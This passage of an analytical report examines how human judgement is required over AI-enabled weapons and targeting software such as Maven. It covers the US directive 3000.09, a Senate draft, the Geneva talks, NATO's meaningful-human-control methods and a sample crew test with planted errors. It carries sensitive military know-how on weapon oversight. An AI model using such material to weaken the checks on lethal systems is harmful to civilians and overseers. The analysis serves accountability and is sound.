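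Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven was critical to protecting civilians in war. Outsiders cannot check that claim or the opposite one, because they cannot tell which strikes to examine. Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment, who interviewed Manson about her book, complained that the government won't tell the public what such systems do or whether they work. The Pentagon could test Palantir's claim by comparing the number of civilians killed in strikes made with and without Maven, in the same months and under the same rules. It could publish the result without naming any targets. Instead, it decided this year to make Maven a permanent programme across the armed forces.

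## What the US directive and the Geneva draft demand of people

A rule that only required a person to approve each target would have changed little in Gaza or Minab, since people apparently approved the targets there. A better rule would have to distinguish a real check from a nominal one. Suppose a trained operator approves every target a system proposes, taking ten seconds over each. A human is in the loop for every attack, but she hardly has time to compare a building with a recent photograph, let alone call someone who knows the area.

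Two texts deal most directly with what people must do when weapons act partly by themselves. The US Department of Defense has had a directive since 2012, which American forces must follow. In September 2026, government experts in Geneva agreed on the elements of a possible international instrument, which are not yet binding. Neither text clearly forbids the ten-second approvals.

### What counts as "appropriate" judgement

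The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) mainly requires designers to build weapons so that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" whenever force is used. The glossary defines "failure", "fielding" and "unintended engagement", but not "appropriate". Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), an essay on the American position published at West Point, explains that this vagueness is deliberate because the right amount of judgement varies with the weapon and the mission. A system defending against drones may need less human input at the moment of firing than a loitering munition, which is a weapon that circles while it looks for a target, would need over a city.

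A weapon only has to allow its operator to exercise judgement, so it can meet this requirement even when she exercises none. A separate sentence requires anyone who authorises, directs or operates such a weapon to do so "with appropriate care" and to follow the law of war, the weapon's safety rules and the rules of engagement.

The directive does not require a person to approve each attack, or even to watch. The Lieber Institute essay takes the directive's phrase "appropriate levels" to mean that people must be able to understand the system, intervene and override it when necessary, which is stricter than the wording. The directive's definition of an autonomous weapon system includes weapons both with and without a supervisor who can override them, so a weapon may operate without human supervision if senior officials approve it. The best support for the stricter reading is one of the department's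 AI principles, which calls for the ability to deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways, though that ability is of little use if nobody is watching the system.

Weapons that select people as targets are also allowed, subject to the same approval. Breaking Defense's *DoD’s clarified AI policy flashes ‘green light’ for robotic weapons* (2023) reported that the department expanded the directive from 15 pages to 24 in January 2023 without forbidding anyone from developing or deploying autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch (2023) thought the new version showed the department was serious about having a process, but called the revision an inadequate response to the ethical and legal risks.

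### Testing, screens and training

The directive is more specific about what must happen before a weapon reaches its operator. Testers must try it in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else break off or get an operator's input before continuing. A jammed drone can't reach an operator, so it would have to break off once it left those limits. But the commander sets the limits, so a commander who intends a weapon to roam for hours over a large area still meets this requirement.

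The US directive requires screens to show which actions the operator must take and which the system will take, to report the system's status, and to give clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. These requirements would have addressed the second Patriot fratricide of 2003 fairly well, because the officer who ordered launchers to "ready" apparently didn't realise that the computer would then fire. They would have been less help to the captain of the Vincennes, who needed to know whether an aircraft was climbing. The directive aims for "informed" decisions about targets, but its specific requirements for the screen concern the state of the weapon. A display could meet all of them without showing how old the intelligence on a target is.

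Each service must certify that it has trained operators to exercise appropriate judgement, and must review the training periodically so that crews understand what the system can and cannot do. The Army failed to do this with Patriot, whose crews never learned about the misclassified tracks that testers had found. However, the directive leaves certification to the service that wants the weapon, sets no minimum length of training, and does not require anyone to measure how many wrong targets a trained operator catches.

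The US directive aims to reduce "unintended engagements", which the Department of Defense defines as force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. That definition fits a slip or a malfunction better than a mistake, because an operator who bombs a house believing it is a barracks has hit the building she chose. A lawyer could reply that she never intended to attack a family, and the directive does count human error among the causes of failure. But in the Vincennes, Gettysburg and Minab cases, people fired at what they meant to fire at, so a programme focused mainly on weapons going astray would miss a common kind of error.

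### Which weapons need senior approval

Under the US directive, an autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding, though the exemptions are broad. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times, joined by the under secretary for research before development and the under secretary for acquisition before fielding. They have to verify, among other things, that the design allows for human judgement and accounts for risks to anyone who is not a target.

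| Weapon | Senior review? |
|---|---|
| Attacks only targets an operator has selected, and has no autonomous mode | No |
| Defends a staffed base or crewed ship against sudden or massed attacks, under supervision, by engaging equipment | No |
| Defends deployed drones or uncrewed vessels in the same way | No |
| Uses only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as jamming | No |
| Searches an area for a type of tank and attacks what it finds | Yes |
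| Selects people as targets by itself | Yes |

Aegis and Patriot would probably both qualify for the second exemption when they defend ships or bases, even in their automatic modes. The exemption is limited to "materiel", which excludes people as targets but presumably includes aircraft with people inside, such as the Tornado and the Iranian airliner in which people died. There is a reasonable case for the exemption, since a crew under missile attack needs a system that works fast. The armed forces also have decades of experience with these systems, although much of it is of accidents. Exempt weapons must still meet the directive's requirements for testing, screens and training.

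According to Human Rights Watch, no weapon was known to have gone through the senior review as of 2019. Perhaps nobody had proposed a weapon that needed it, or perhaps the exemptions covered nearly every proposal. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review when there is an urgent military need. A weapon that receives a waiver must still allow for appropriate judgement, but the senior officials do not check whether it does.

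### Software that only proposes targets

The directive applies only to weapon systems. It covers software that points out possible targets if that software is part of the weapon, as it is in Patriot. It apparently does not cover a separate program that lists buildings for someone else to strike, which would exclude the Maven Smart System. This exclusion is open to dispute, because the directive takes its definition of "weapon system" from another document, and a lawyer might argue that a targeting program and the missiles it serves form one system. Even if the directive did cover Maven, its requirements would fit awkwardly, since most of them concern what happens after someone activates a weapon.

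The law of war and the department's 2020 AI principles still apply when the military uses Maven. The principles require personnel to use "appropriate levels of judgment and care" with AI, but they are only a few sentences long. The detailed duties on screens, training and testing are in the directive, so the Pentagon's most detailed rules on human judgement probably did not cover the software that reportedly recommended the school in Minab as a target.

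The 2023 version still appears to be in force, as the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (summer 2026) treats it as current policy. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (July 2026) argued that the definitions need an update because people can't agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

### Ten seconds under the directive

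If the ten-second operator's weapon cannot attack without her approval, the Department of Defense would call it semi-autonomous. Its software may find possible targets, alert her to them and rank the ones she selects, provided she keeps control over the decision to select each one. This arrangement meets that condition on a plain reading, because the software identifies a potential target and she selects it by approving it. One could still argue that somebody who accepts 360 proposals an hour controls very little.

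Requiring an operator to approve every target takes a weapon out of the senior review. In that review, before an autonomous weapon reaches the field, reviewers must verify that tests have shown its screens and training allow people to exercise appropriate judgement. A strict reviewer could use that clause to ask how many wrong targets operators catch in ten seconds. But the clause doesn't apply to weapons that need approval for every target, where a nominal check is most likely to pass for a real one. A developer who wants to avoid the review therefore has a reason to add an approval button, whether or not anyone will have time to use it properly.

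The duty of "appropriate care" is more promising. Ten seconds may be all that anyone has to assess missiles approaching a ship, but it looks careless for buildings on tomorrow's target list. The law of war separately requires attackers to do what is feasible to verify a target, so a commander who imposed that pace without need could be breaking the law. But that restriction would come mostly from the law of war, which would apply even without the directive.

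### The Senate committee's version

The Senate Armed Services Committee has proposed firmer wording than the directive's. Its draft of the annual defence policy bill, finished on 10 June 2026, would require the department to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment". A weapon that allows people to exercise judgement would no longer be enough, because the department would also have to make sure that they exercised it.

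The draft also partly defines the phrase. According to the Arms Control Association, systems would have to let operators supervise them and intervene, include a fail-safe for manual control, supply adequate monitoring data, and keep records of the data and logic behind each choice of target. The committee would write the directive's review process into law, so the department could no longer drop it on its own. It would also prohibit the use of AI in any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, though it did not adopt a separate proposal to keep AI out of nuclear targeting.

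The most useful provision for human oversight may be a repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. If units reported near misses honestly, analysts could begin to estimate how often human checks work and in what conditions, which they cannot do from accident reports alone. But units might under-report near misses, since these can embarrass the crew involved.

An operator who looks at a target for ten seconds would probably comply with this text too. The committee set no minimum time and did not define "appropriate", and the records it wants describe why the software chose a target, not how long a person looked at it. Enforcement is also uncertain. The draft relies on the Pentagon's office of operational testing, which found Patriot training inadequate, and the administration's budget request would cut that office's funds by two-thirds.

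The committee urged the department to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and AI. It also largely adopted a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, which the Republican majority accepted into the base text. This suggests that both parties support wording on human judgement when it comes with support for the weapons. However, a committee draft is not binding until both chambers pass the bill and the president signs it.

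### Anthropic and "any lawful use"

Some of the same questions arose earlier in 2026 in a contract dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, whose model Claude was part of Maven. The Pentagon resisted additional contractual restrictions on fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance and insisted on access for "any lawful use", according to the Lieber Institute essay. The Pentagon then reached an agreement with OpenAI that referred to existing policy requirements for human control.

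The directive is a good argument for a contractual limit, because it allows weapons that nobody watches, one official can waive its review, and the department can rewrite it without asking Congress. A supplier that agrees to any lawful use accepts whatever the policy becomes. A contract that refers to existing requirements protects people only as far as those requirements do, and perhaps only while they remain in force.

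The Pentagon also has a good argument. Voters can remove a government but not a software company, and a commander in battle should not have to work out whether a supplier would call a weapon "fully" autonomous. If every supplier wrote its own limits, the same unit might operate under several incompatible sets of rules. A statute would meet both objections, because elected officials would set the limit and the department could not change it alone. This is another reason the Senate draft matters.

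A ban on fully autonomous weapons would not have covered the use of AI that has since drawn the most criticism. In Maven, a person approves the targets that software proposes. A company could therefore enforce such a ban strictly while its model supplied all 360 targets to the operator who spends ten seconds on each.

### What the Geneva text asks

The diplomats in Geneva work under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. For most of their three years of talks, the central phrase was "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which means that people must exercise both, but how much, what kind and when depend on the situation. In 2025 the chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, asked delegates whether the law always requires direct control while a weapon selects and attacks a target, or whether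 people can sometimes exercise control earlier. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* reproduces his questions. A state that considers earlier control sufficient can accept a human off the loop.

American delegates disliked even this phrase, and in March 2026 they rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. The Lieber Institute essay summarises their case in three arguments: existing law already requires judgement where it matters, a fixed standard would hamper forces whose enemies ignore it, and people remain accountable whatever the machine does. The second argument is fair against a rule requiring, say, two minutes for each target, which would leave a ship defenceless. But it is weak against "context-appropriate" control, which isn't a fixed standard. "Good faith" is also a low bar. The captains of the Vincennes and the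 Gettysburg would have met it, since both sincerely believed they were under attack.

The December 2025 draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (CCW GGE on LAWS, 2025), was more concrete and included possible limits on the types of target, the duration and area of an operation, and the number of attacks. The limits on duration and area reduce the chance that the scene changes after a person last looked. The limit on the number of attacks reduces the harm from errors that nobody foresaw. If a weapon picks a wrong target one time in ten and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong attack is 27 per cent for a weapon allowed three attacks and 88 per cent for one allowed 20. Real errors are seldom independent, because a weapon that mistakes one school bus for a troop carrier will probably mistake the next one too. The limit still helps then, because a weapon allowed three attacks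 can destroy at most three buses.

Earlier versions of the Geneva draft had restricted autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. That restriction was gone by July 2026. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross asked for it back. It gave the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to civilian use. The bus is a lawful target only while it is in military use, and a weapon that recognises buses cannot detect when that use has ended. A tank is always a military objective, so the restriction would remove many of the cases in which a decision made in advance goes out of date. It would also rule out targets that armies often want to hit, such as a house with a sniper in it.

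The ICRC also wanted a ban on autonomous weapons that target people directly. It doubted that such weapons could be used in realistic combat without a serious risk of attacking civilians, or soldiers who were wounded or surrendering. It added that police forces and armed groups might also acquire them.

### What the last week removed

The experts met for the last time from 31 August to 4 September. By the Thursday they had a revised draft, and much of the argument was over single words. An automatic transcript of that day's session, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), records Sri Lanka's objection to the phrase "as feasible", which the chair had added to the paragraph on exercising judgement. The delegate said the phrase turned a legal duty into "a discretionary operational preference" and could excuse unmonitored attacks during intense fighting.

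"Feasible" is an established term in the law of war, and no rule can require the impossible. The term's effect depends on whose options are considered. An operator with 360 targets and one hour can feasibly spend only ten seconds on each. But it may have been feasible for her commander to assign more reviewers, shorten the list or start a day earlier. The ten-second reviews would breach a rule based on what was feasible for the whole command, but not one based only on what was feasible for the operator.

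Other speakers noticed that the draft had dropped "human" before "control" in two places. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, feared that governments could now treat the control measures as optional. Several delegations, including Cuba, Germany and New Zealand, regretted the loss of a paragraph from the December draft. It had said that states should not manufacture, acquire, stockpile or transfer autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully, with a small exception for training and countermeasures.

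The experts extended their session past Friday evening and adopted their report by consensus early on Saturday. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) attributes the weakening of the text to Russia, the United States and others. Delegates removed references to design and development, ethical considerations, explainability, predictability, reliability and traceability. The last three were still in Thursday's draft, so delegates removed them in the last two days.

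Those words matter to operators because a person can't sensibly supervise a weapon whose behaviour she can't predict. Part of the idea survived, and when in den Bosch presented the report the following week, he described a requirement that people be able to understand a weapon's use and expected effects in different circumstances, according to a United Nations transcript. He also said the text still specifies how people exercise control and judgement. Human Rights Watch does not list the limits on targets, area, duration and number among the losses, and it considered the text a sufficient basis for negotiations.

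### Ten seconds in Geneva

The Geneva text applies only to autonomous weapons, and the ten-second operator may not be using one. The experts excluded weapons whose specific targets people have determined themselves. According to a United Nations transcript, In den Bosch explained before the text's adoption that this exclusion covers a weapon used against a particular formation that planners have identified, but not one that chooses its own targets within a category. The American directive makes almost the same distinction, accepting a particular formation of enemy tanks as a human selection but not a model of tank.

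Delegates had also considered excluding a weapon from the draft only if people determined both the target and the moment of engagement. The draft would then have covered more of the drones that finish an attack after losing contact. One delegation objected that people have already made the critical judgement once they have chosen the target, according to another United Nations transcript. That objection is reasonable when the gap between choosing the target and striking it is 20 seconds, but much less so when it is two hours.

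The definition depends on what a weapon can do, so the text covers an operator's ten-second approval if her weapon also has an automatic mode, but apparently not if it has none.

The July 2024 draft dealt with her more directly. Its definition also covered weapons that need "only nominal human input after activation", wording that Article 36 welcomed in its *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024) as a way to close loopholes. In den Bosch did not mention any such clause when he explained the 2026 definition. Such a clause would have raised the hard but worthwhile question of how to tell nominal input from real input.

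| Text | Weapon that needs her approval | Separate program that lists targets | Are ten-second approvals forbidden? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Covered, without senior review | Apparently not covered | Not as such; "appropriate care" may require longer |
| Senate committee draft | Covered | Possibly covered, as it also deals with military AI | Not as such; the department must ensure that people exercise judgement |
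| Geneva draft, July 2024 | Covered if her input is nominal | Probably not covered | Arguably, if she exercises no real judgement |
| Geneva elements, September 2026 | Covered if it can also attack without her | Not covered | No; the elements are not binding |

Even a binding version of the Geneva draft might not be enough. In its January *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026), Human Rights Watch pointed out that the December draft told states to preserve judgement and control but did not clearly prohibit weapons that lack them. A government could admit that its operators had too little time, promise to improve and keep the weapon. A September draft did include provisions on automation bias, which Peru praised. These fit the problem of an operator with ten seconds to decide better than anything in the US directive, but their effect would depend on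 whether states had to adopt them.

### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

The convention's members met from 16 November to decide what to do with the experts' text. They decide by consensus, so any of the 128 parties can block a decision.

| Who | What they wanted |
|---|---|
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | A binding protocol, with a draft ready in 2027 |
| Elmer Schialer of Peru, who chaired the relevant committee | Negotiations on a draft protocol, finished by 2028 |
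| United States | Voluntary norms |
| Russia | More discussion, with no new prohibitions |

Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026) reports that Schialer's plan allowed 15 days of negotiation in each of the next two years, and that 163 countries had voted for a UN resolution on the subject in late October. The number of states counted as wanting a treaty depends on the question. In September, Human Rights Watch counted 76 that supported moving to negotiations, 70 of them parties to the convention. During the conference, the Stop Killer Robots campaign's own count rose to 98, as announced in its *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The legal news service Jurist describes those 98 as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one, which is a looser test.

 

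Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, gives the most detailed account of the final night, though he favours a treaty. Earlier in the week, a clear majority had backed the plan for a binding protocol by 2028, but by Thursday evening delegates had put alternatives beside every important word of the proposal. On Friday the proposed protocol became a "framework protocol", a term that nobody seemed able to explain. At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the text on the screen was a mandate to negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions", with its legal force left open. Russia reportedly objected to that phrase and to "negotiate". By half past three, both had been removed, and states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

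Jurist reports that the experts will work on that instrument in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend whether it should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. Switzerland, which presided, called this a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

The change of verb probably matters less than the campaigners' disappointment suggests. Russia or the United States could also have blocked a protocol at the end of a formal negotiation, because adopting one requires consensus too. The loss of the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions" may matter more, since supporters will now have to argue for including any.

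Løvold concludes that states serious about binding rules will have to pursue them outside this convention. Governments concluded the treaties banning anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions that way, but Russia and the United States joined neither treaty. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could set a stricter standard for human control than the two countries would accept in Geneva, but it would not bind their operators.

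## NATO's proposals for building human control into a system

Armies have to tell engineers what to build, so engineers can't wait for diplomats to agree on what human control means. A research group in NATO's Science and Technology Organization spent four years trying to turn human control into something a designer could specify and a tester could check. NATO released the group's report, *Human Systems Integration for Meaningful Human Control Over AI-Based Systems* (2025), on 14 January 2026. The group identified 17 methods, from design guidelines to measures of situation awareness, and stressed that there is no universal solution, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *NATO report on human control in military AI*.

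Boardman and McNeish explain the group's approach in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*. Both work at Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, and Boardman belonged to the group. The group defined control as people's ability to make informed choices early enough to bring about an effect they want or prevent one they don't. An earlier NATO team had divided control into six dimensions. The examples in the table come from the incidents already described, not from NATO.

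| What the person needs | Someone who lacked it |
|---|---|
| Freedom to choose among possible actions | Patriot operators in automatic mode, who could stop an engagement but hardly shape it |
| Means of changing what the system does | A Ukrainian drone operator whose radio link has failed |
| Time to decide and act | The crew that shot down the Tornado |
| Understanding of the situation | The Vincennes's crew, who thought a climbing airliner was descending |
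| Understanding of the system | The Gettysburg's crew, who didn't know their identification equipment was failing |
| Ability to predict the system's behaviour | The Patriot director whose order to get ready set off a launch |

Boardman and McNeish treat each dimension as a matter of degree. The weakest dimension is a better guide to how much control someone has than the average of them all, because a drone operator who understands the situation perfectly still cannot stop the drone if the radio link is dead.

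The NATO group also distinguishes control in real time from control set beforehand. Boardman and McNeish accept that real-time supervision is sometimes impossible, for example when an enemy jams the link or a defensive weapon must react too fast. People then have to set limits and abort rules in advance, and allow for the moral and legal problems that might arise. NATO's idea of meaningful control therefore allows a human to be off the loop, provided that people foresaw enough of what could happen. This is difficult in a town, where a soldier may surrender or a bus may arrive.

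### From dividing the work to checking the results

The group's first step is to decide which tasks to give to people and which to the machine. Bainbridge complained that designers automate what they can and leave people the rest. Boardman and McNeish instead want designers to analyse users' needs and the task first, then review the division of tasks regularly and treat a loss of human involvement as a risk like any other.

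*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) describes a way of dividing decisions between software and people that has been tested in experiments. The software produces a set of answers that contains the right one with at least a chosen probability. If the set has only one answer, the software decides, and if it has several, a person chooses among them. For certain tasks, people restricted to the set did better than people free to pick any answer. But the probability is reliable only while new cases resemble the ones engineers used to set it, so it may no longer hold if an enemy changes his drones. The method also leaves no person to catch the software's mistakes in the cases where its confidence is highest.

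For the design stage, the group drafted sample requirements for each of the six dimensions. Under one, a system must give a trained person "[sufficient time]" to understand the situation and the system, predict what it will do, decide and act. Under another, it must let people limit where, when or how it acts. Each project has to replace the words in square brackets with something testers can measure.

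This is the most practical part of the proposal and the easiest to abuse. A buyer in a hurry could write "ten seconds" in the brackets for a list of buildings. A number is still better than the "appropriate" judgement in the American directive, because a lawyer can ask where it came from and a tester can find out what operators miss in that time.

The next proposal is to train commanders as well as operators. They have to learn, and be tested on, the system's modes, abilities and limits, which the Patriot crews of 2003 had not learned.

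Boardman and McNeish want testers to assess people and machine together, across every intended use, and again when the system joins a larger network. A crew can have good control of one gun but lose that control when several guns share a radar picture, because the crew may receive a wrong label from another gun and be unable to tell where it came from. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) describes a technique that suits such tests, in which Gorman and colleagues deliberately disturb a simulated task and measure how the people and the machine behave before, during and after the disturbance. The committee found such work promising but wanted more research to develop and validate it.

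Once a system is in service, units are supposed to review how people use it and report failures, misuse and any loss of control. These reviews matter most when the system is new, when engineers have retrained it, or when it moves to a different setting. A report also has to reach someone who can act on it, and the analyst's note about the school in Minab did not.

The group connects all this with a "holistic bow-tie model", which Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues (2024) set out in an earlier book chapter, *Holistic bow-tie model of meaningful human control over effective systems*. The model links the operator and machine to organisations and societies, and even to Earth and space, according to GovConExec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems*. Its breadth is a fair reminder that a staffing decision made far away can ruin an operator's control, but it is less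 helpful to an engineer with a limited budget who needs to know which problem to fix first.

The group presents its methods as a basis for further research. Other fields have long used individual components such as training and task analysis, but that isn't evidence that the 17 methods together would prevent wrongful attacks. NATO STO's summary of a symposium on human control in information warfare concluded that researchers still had to develop robust ways to measure such control.

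### Teams and bounds

Much of the thinking behind NATO's work comes from TNO, a Dutch research institute. Jurriaan van Diggelen, a senior researcher there, chairs several NATO groups on the subject. His *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (2023) summarises an approach that treats people and machines as a team and looks for control in the team as a whole. TNO's main tool is the "team design pattern", a reusable plan of who does what and when. *Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control* (2025) bases such plans on theories of situation awareness and decision-making. It argues that work on human control has made too little use of cognitive engineering and human factors, the fields that study how people work with machines.

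In a pattern called "mixed control", people set some limits beforehand and make other decisions during the operation. Suppose a platoon sends a ground robot into a tunnel. The commander decides in advance that it may open doors but not fire, and the robot calls a soldier if it meets a person. A designer can draw this plan before anyone builds the robot, and an officer can object that the soldier will be busy or that radio doesn't work underground. Van Diggelen also warns of the burden on a person who serves as the failsafe. The patterns help find such problems early, but a diagram linking the robot to a soldier doesn't show whether the soldier will be able to answer the robot's question.

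In *Bounded Autonomy*, the psychologist Jan Maarten Schraagen (2024) argues that no weapon is simply autonomous. He adapts Herbert Simon's argument that people are never simply rational but reason within limits of knowledge and time. A weapon also works within limits, because people switch it on and program the kinds of target it may attack, even when it then searches a wide area by itself. In Schraagen's view, people can control the weapon because they set those limits.

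Two allies could also agree on everything a weapon does but disagree about whether it is autonomous, because definitions differ. Schraagen points out that the American definition covers automatic ship guns from the 1970s that contain no AI, because they select and engage targets after someone activates them. NATO's terminology database defines autonomy as working within programmed parameters, without outside intervention, based on "acquired knowledge" and an evolving awareness of the situation. The guns meet this definition only if a fixed list of target features counts as knowledge.

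Schraagen is right that bounds make control possible, but every weapon has some bounds. Article 36 had made the same point about human control. A gun that may fire only at objects over two kilometres of empty sea is bounded, and so is a drone that may attack any truck in a large city. The useful questions are how tight the bounds are and how well people can predict what will happen inside them.

He also supports his case with the failures of self-driving cars, and suggests that the feared weapons may never materialise. That part of his case is weaker now that driverless taxis carry paying passengers in several American cities. However, the taxis only operate inside areas that their operators chose and mapped, which is a fairly strict form of bounded autonomy.

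### Four conditions for an effective overseer

NATO's dimensions mostly concern what the system and the situation allow. Sterz and colleagues pay more attention to the overseer. They see reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight, and argue that an overseer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions.

A human overseer needs causal power, meaning that she can do something to change the outcome. A broken stop button gives her only a "pseudo-option", and so does a workplace that ignores her objections by default. She also needs epistemic access, which is sufficient but not necessarily perfect knowledge of the danger and the remedy. She needs self-control, so that she can choose an action and carry it through. Sterz and colleagues give the example of overseeing a fleet of driverless vehicles, a job so dull that a normal person's mind would wander. Finally, she needs fitting intentions,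 since an operator who only wants to finish a list of targets may approve one she doubts.

They argue that the first three conditions are together enough to make someone morally responsible. An operator who lacks one of them may then be a poor choice for blame as well as a poor safeguard. Boardman and McNeish mention the "moral crumple zone", a term for a person who takes the blame for a system she could hardly influence.

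"If and only if" is too strong, because an operator could meet all four conditions and still misread an ambiguous radar track. Sterz and colleagues could reply that she lacked sufficient knowledge, but if "sufficient" means enough to get the answer right, nobody can tell beforehand whether she has it. The conditions work better as a list of ways oversight fails. Sterz and colleagues support them with a conceptual argument that draws on other people's experiments, and did not test whether overseers who meet them catch more errors.

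They do cite a stricter proposal from critics of human oversight, to require evidence that people can oversee a system before any rule relies on them. For weapons, this would shift the burden of proof to the army, which could not count a crew as a safeguard until it had shown how many errors the crew stops.

### When the system changes after the test

Such evidence goes out of date if the system is adaptive. Its behaviour may change because it learns from new data or because engineers update it, even though the operator's screen looks the same. Her understanding of the system comes from training on the old version, and the test results also describe that version. JAPCC, a NATO-accredited centre for air power, lists adaptive systems as especially hard to test, validate and certify.

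An update can improve the software but make the crew and software perform worse together. Suppose, with invented figures, that a gun's software mislabels 50 of every 1,000 tracks, mostly birds at dawn. The crew has learned to distrust it at dawn and catches 40 of the errors, so ten get through. An update then cuts the errors to 20 but spreads them across situations where the crew has never had reason to doubt the software. If the crew catches six of them, 14 get through. Testers who examined only the software would report that it had become much safer.

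Letting people and machines learn together doesn't remove the problem. *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (2025) models a planner and an AI that spend an hour weighing an attack on an air-defence network against the loss of civilian fibre links. Feedback makes both more competent in the first 30 minutes. The calculated military advantage still falls below zero and the expected harm to civilians stays high, although a limit on the AI's autonomy caps that harm. These results are calculated from assumed values for human and machine skill, not observed in real planners, but they illustrate how a team can get better at a task while the attack loses its military justification.

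Boardman and McNeish call for rapid retesting whenever engineers refine, retrain or adapt a system, and for a new assessment of human control when the surroundings change. They list doing this quickly during an operation as a problem that still needs work. The American directive already requires new tests when a weapon's operating state changes, for example through machine learning.

Lawyers face a similar question. Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires member states to check whether a new weapon would be unlawful, and the ICRC's guidance extends this to modified weapons. It seems sensible to require a new review only when an update changes what the weapon can attack, where it can work, or how well it tells targets from everything else. A strict reading could require one after every update, but that would overwhelm reviewers with trivial changes. A weapon that learned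 continuously in the field would change too often to be reviewed this way. Engineers could instead switch off learning during operations, retrain the software at home, and release numbered versions that testers and lawyers have examined.

Testing causes considerable delay. To be 95 per cent confident that a fault occurs in fewer than 1 per cent of engagements, testers need 299 independent trials without a fault. At 15 minutes each, the trials take about 75 hours, or more than nine eight-hour days. If the enemy changes its drones every fortnight, the new version would be in service for less than five days before it needed replacing.

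Testers could replay recorded radar tracks through the software overnight, but a crew can't work that fast. A reasonable compromise is to test the crew mainly on the tracks that the old and new versions treat differently. Delaying an update can also kill people, since the old version may miss the enemy's latest drone. A commander might therefore use an urgent update before the tests are finished, provided a person approves each shot until they are.

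### A gun that defends a base against drones

These proposals are easier to judge when applied to a single weapon. Phalanx and Goalkeeper, two of the ship guns Schraagen discusses, fire at whatever matches a profile of speed and angle of approach, within limits that operators set. They will also destroy friendly objects that match the profile. A hypothetical gun at an air base could work similarly, with a camera and software that labels each track as a hostile drone, a friendly drone, a bird or a crewed aircraft. It fires at hostile drones after eight seconds unless the operator stops it. The figures in this example are invented.

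Designers assign tracking and aiming to the gun. The base commander sets its hours and range, and the sectors where it may never fire, such as the helicopter route and the direction of the nearest village. The operator judges the remaining tracks. Her screen shows the camera picture beside the label so she can check one against the other, and her stop button cuts the firing circuit directly. In training, she sees the mistakes this version of the software makes.

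Allies that share a weapon must also agree on who may authorize it to fire. In *The Alliance Has No Common Answer To A Machine-Speed Question*, Oktenli (2026) criticizes NATO for making its members' machines work together without settling the authority under which they act. He wants each state to declare its threshold for lethal action in machine-readable form before anyone fields a shared system. Applying the stricter threshold would be the simplest rule, but the most cautious ally would then determine how well everyone is protected.

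To test the crew, examiners plant 60 wrong labels among 500 genuine hostile drones in a simulator. Some friendly aircraft appear as hostile, and some hostile drones appear as birds. The examiners plant about two errors per eight-hour shift over 30 shifts, because an operator who expects an error every few minutes will not suffer the vigilance decrement.

| Measure | Result that counts as failure |
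|---|---|
| Planted errors corrected in time | Fewer than 54 of 60 |
| Time to intervene | More than one correction in ten with less than a second to spare |
| Genuine targets wrongly blocked | More than 10 of 500 |
| Justified overrides, as a share of all overrides | Below 80 per cent |
| Predictions of the gun's next action, when examiners pause the simulation and ask | Fewer than nine in ten correct |

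A crew that corrects exactly 54 errors passes, but its true rate could be from about 80 to 95 per cent. An army that needs to be sure the true rate is at least 90 per cent must plant more errors or require a higher score. Examiners should also report results for friendly aircraft and missed drones separately, since a crew could catch every disguised drone, miss several helicopters and still score well overall.

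The share of justified overrides needs the most cautious interpretation. If the crew corrects 54 errors and wrongly blocks ten genuine targets, 84 per cent of its overrides are justified. If errors were ten times rarer and the crew's habits stayed the same, it would correct between five and six errors for every ten genuine targets it blocked, and only about 35 per cent of its overrides would be justified. A low share in service therefore needn't mean the crew has become careless.

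Airports run a comparable test by inserting pictures of weapons into X-ray images of luggage to see whether screeners notice. An air base can't safely do the same with a live gun. In 2003 a false track on a working Patriot network led to the launch of a real missile, which killed a pilot. Examiners therefore have to use a simulator or disconnect the gun while another one covers the base. Either way, the crew may guess that it is being tested and pay more attention than usual, which would make its score somewhat too high.

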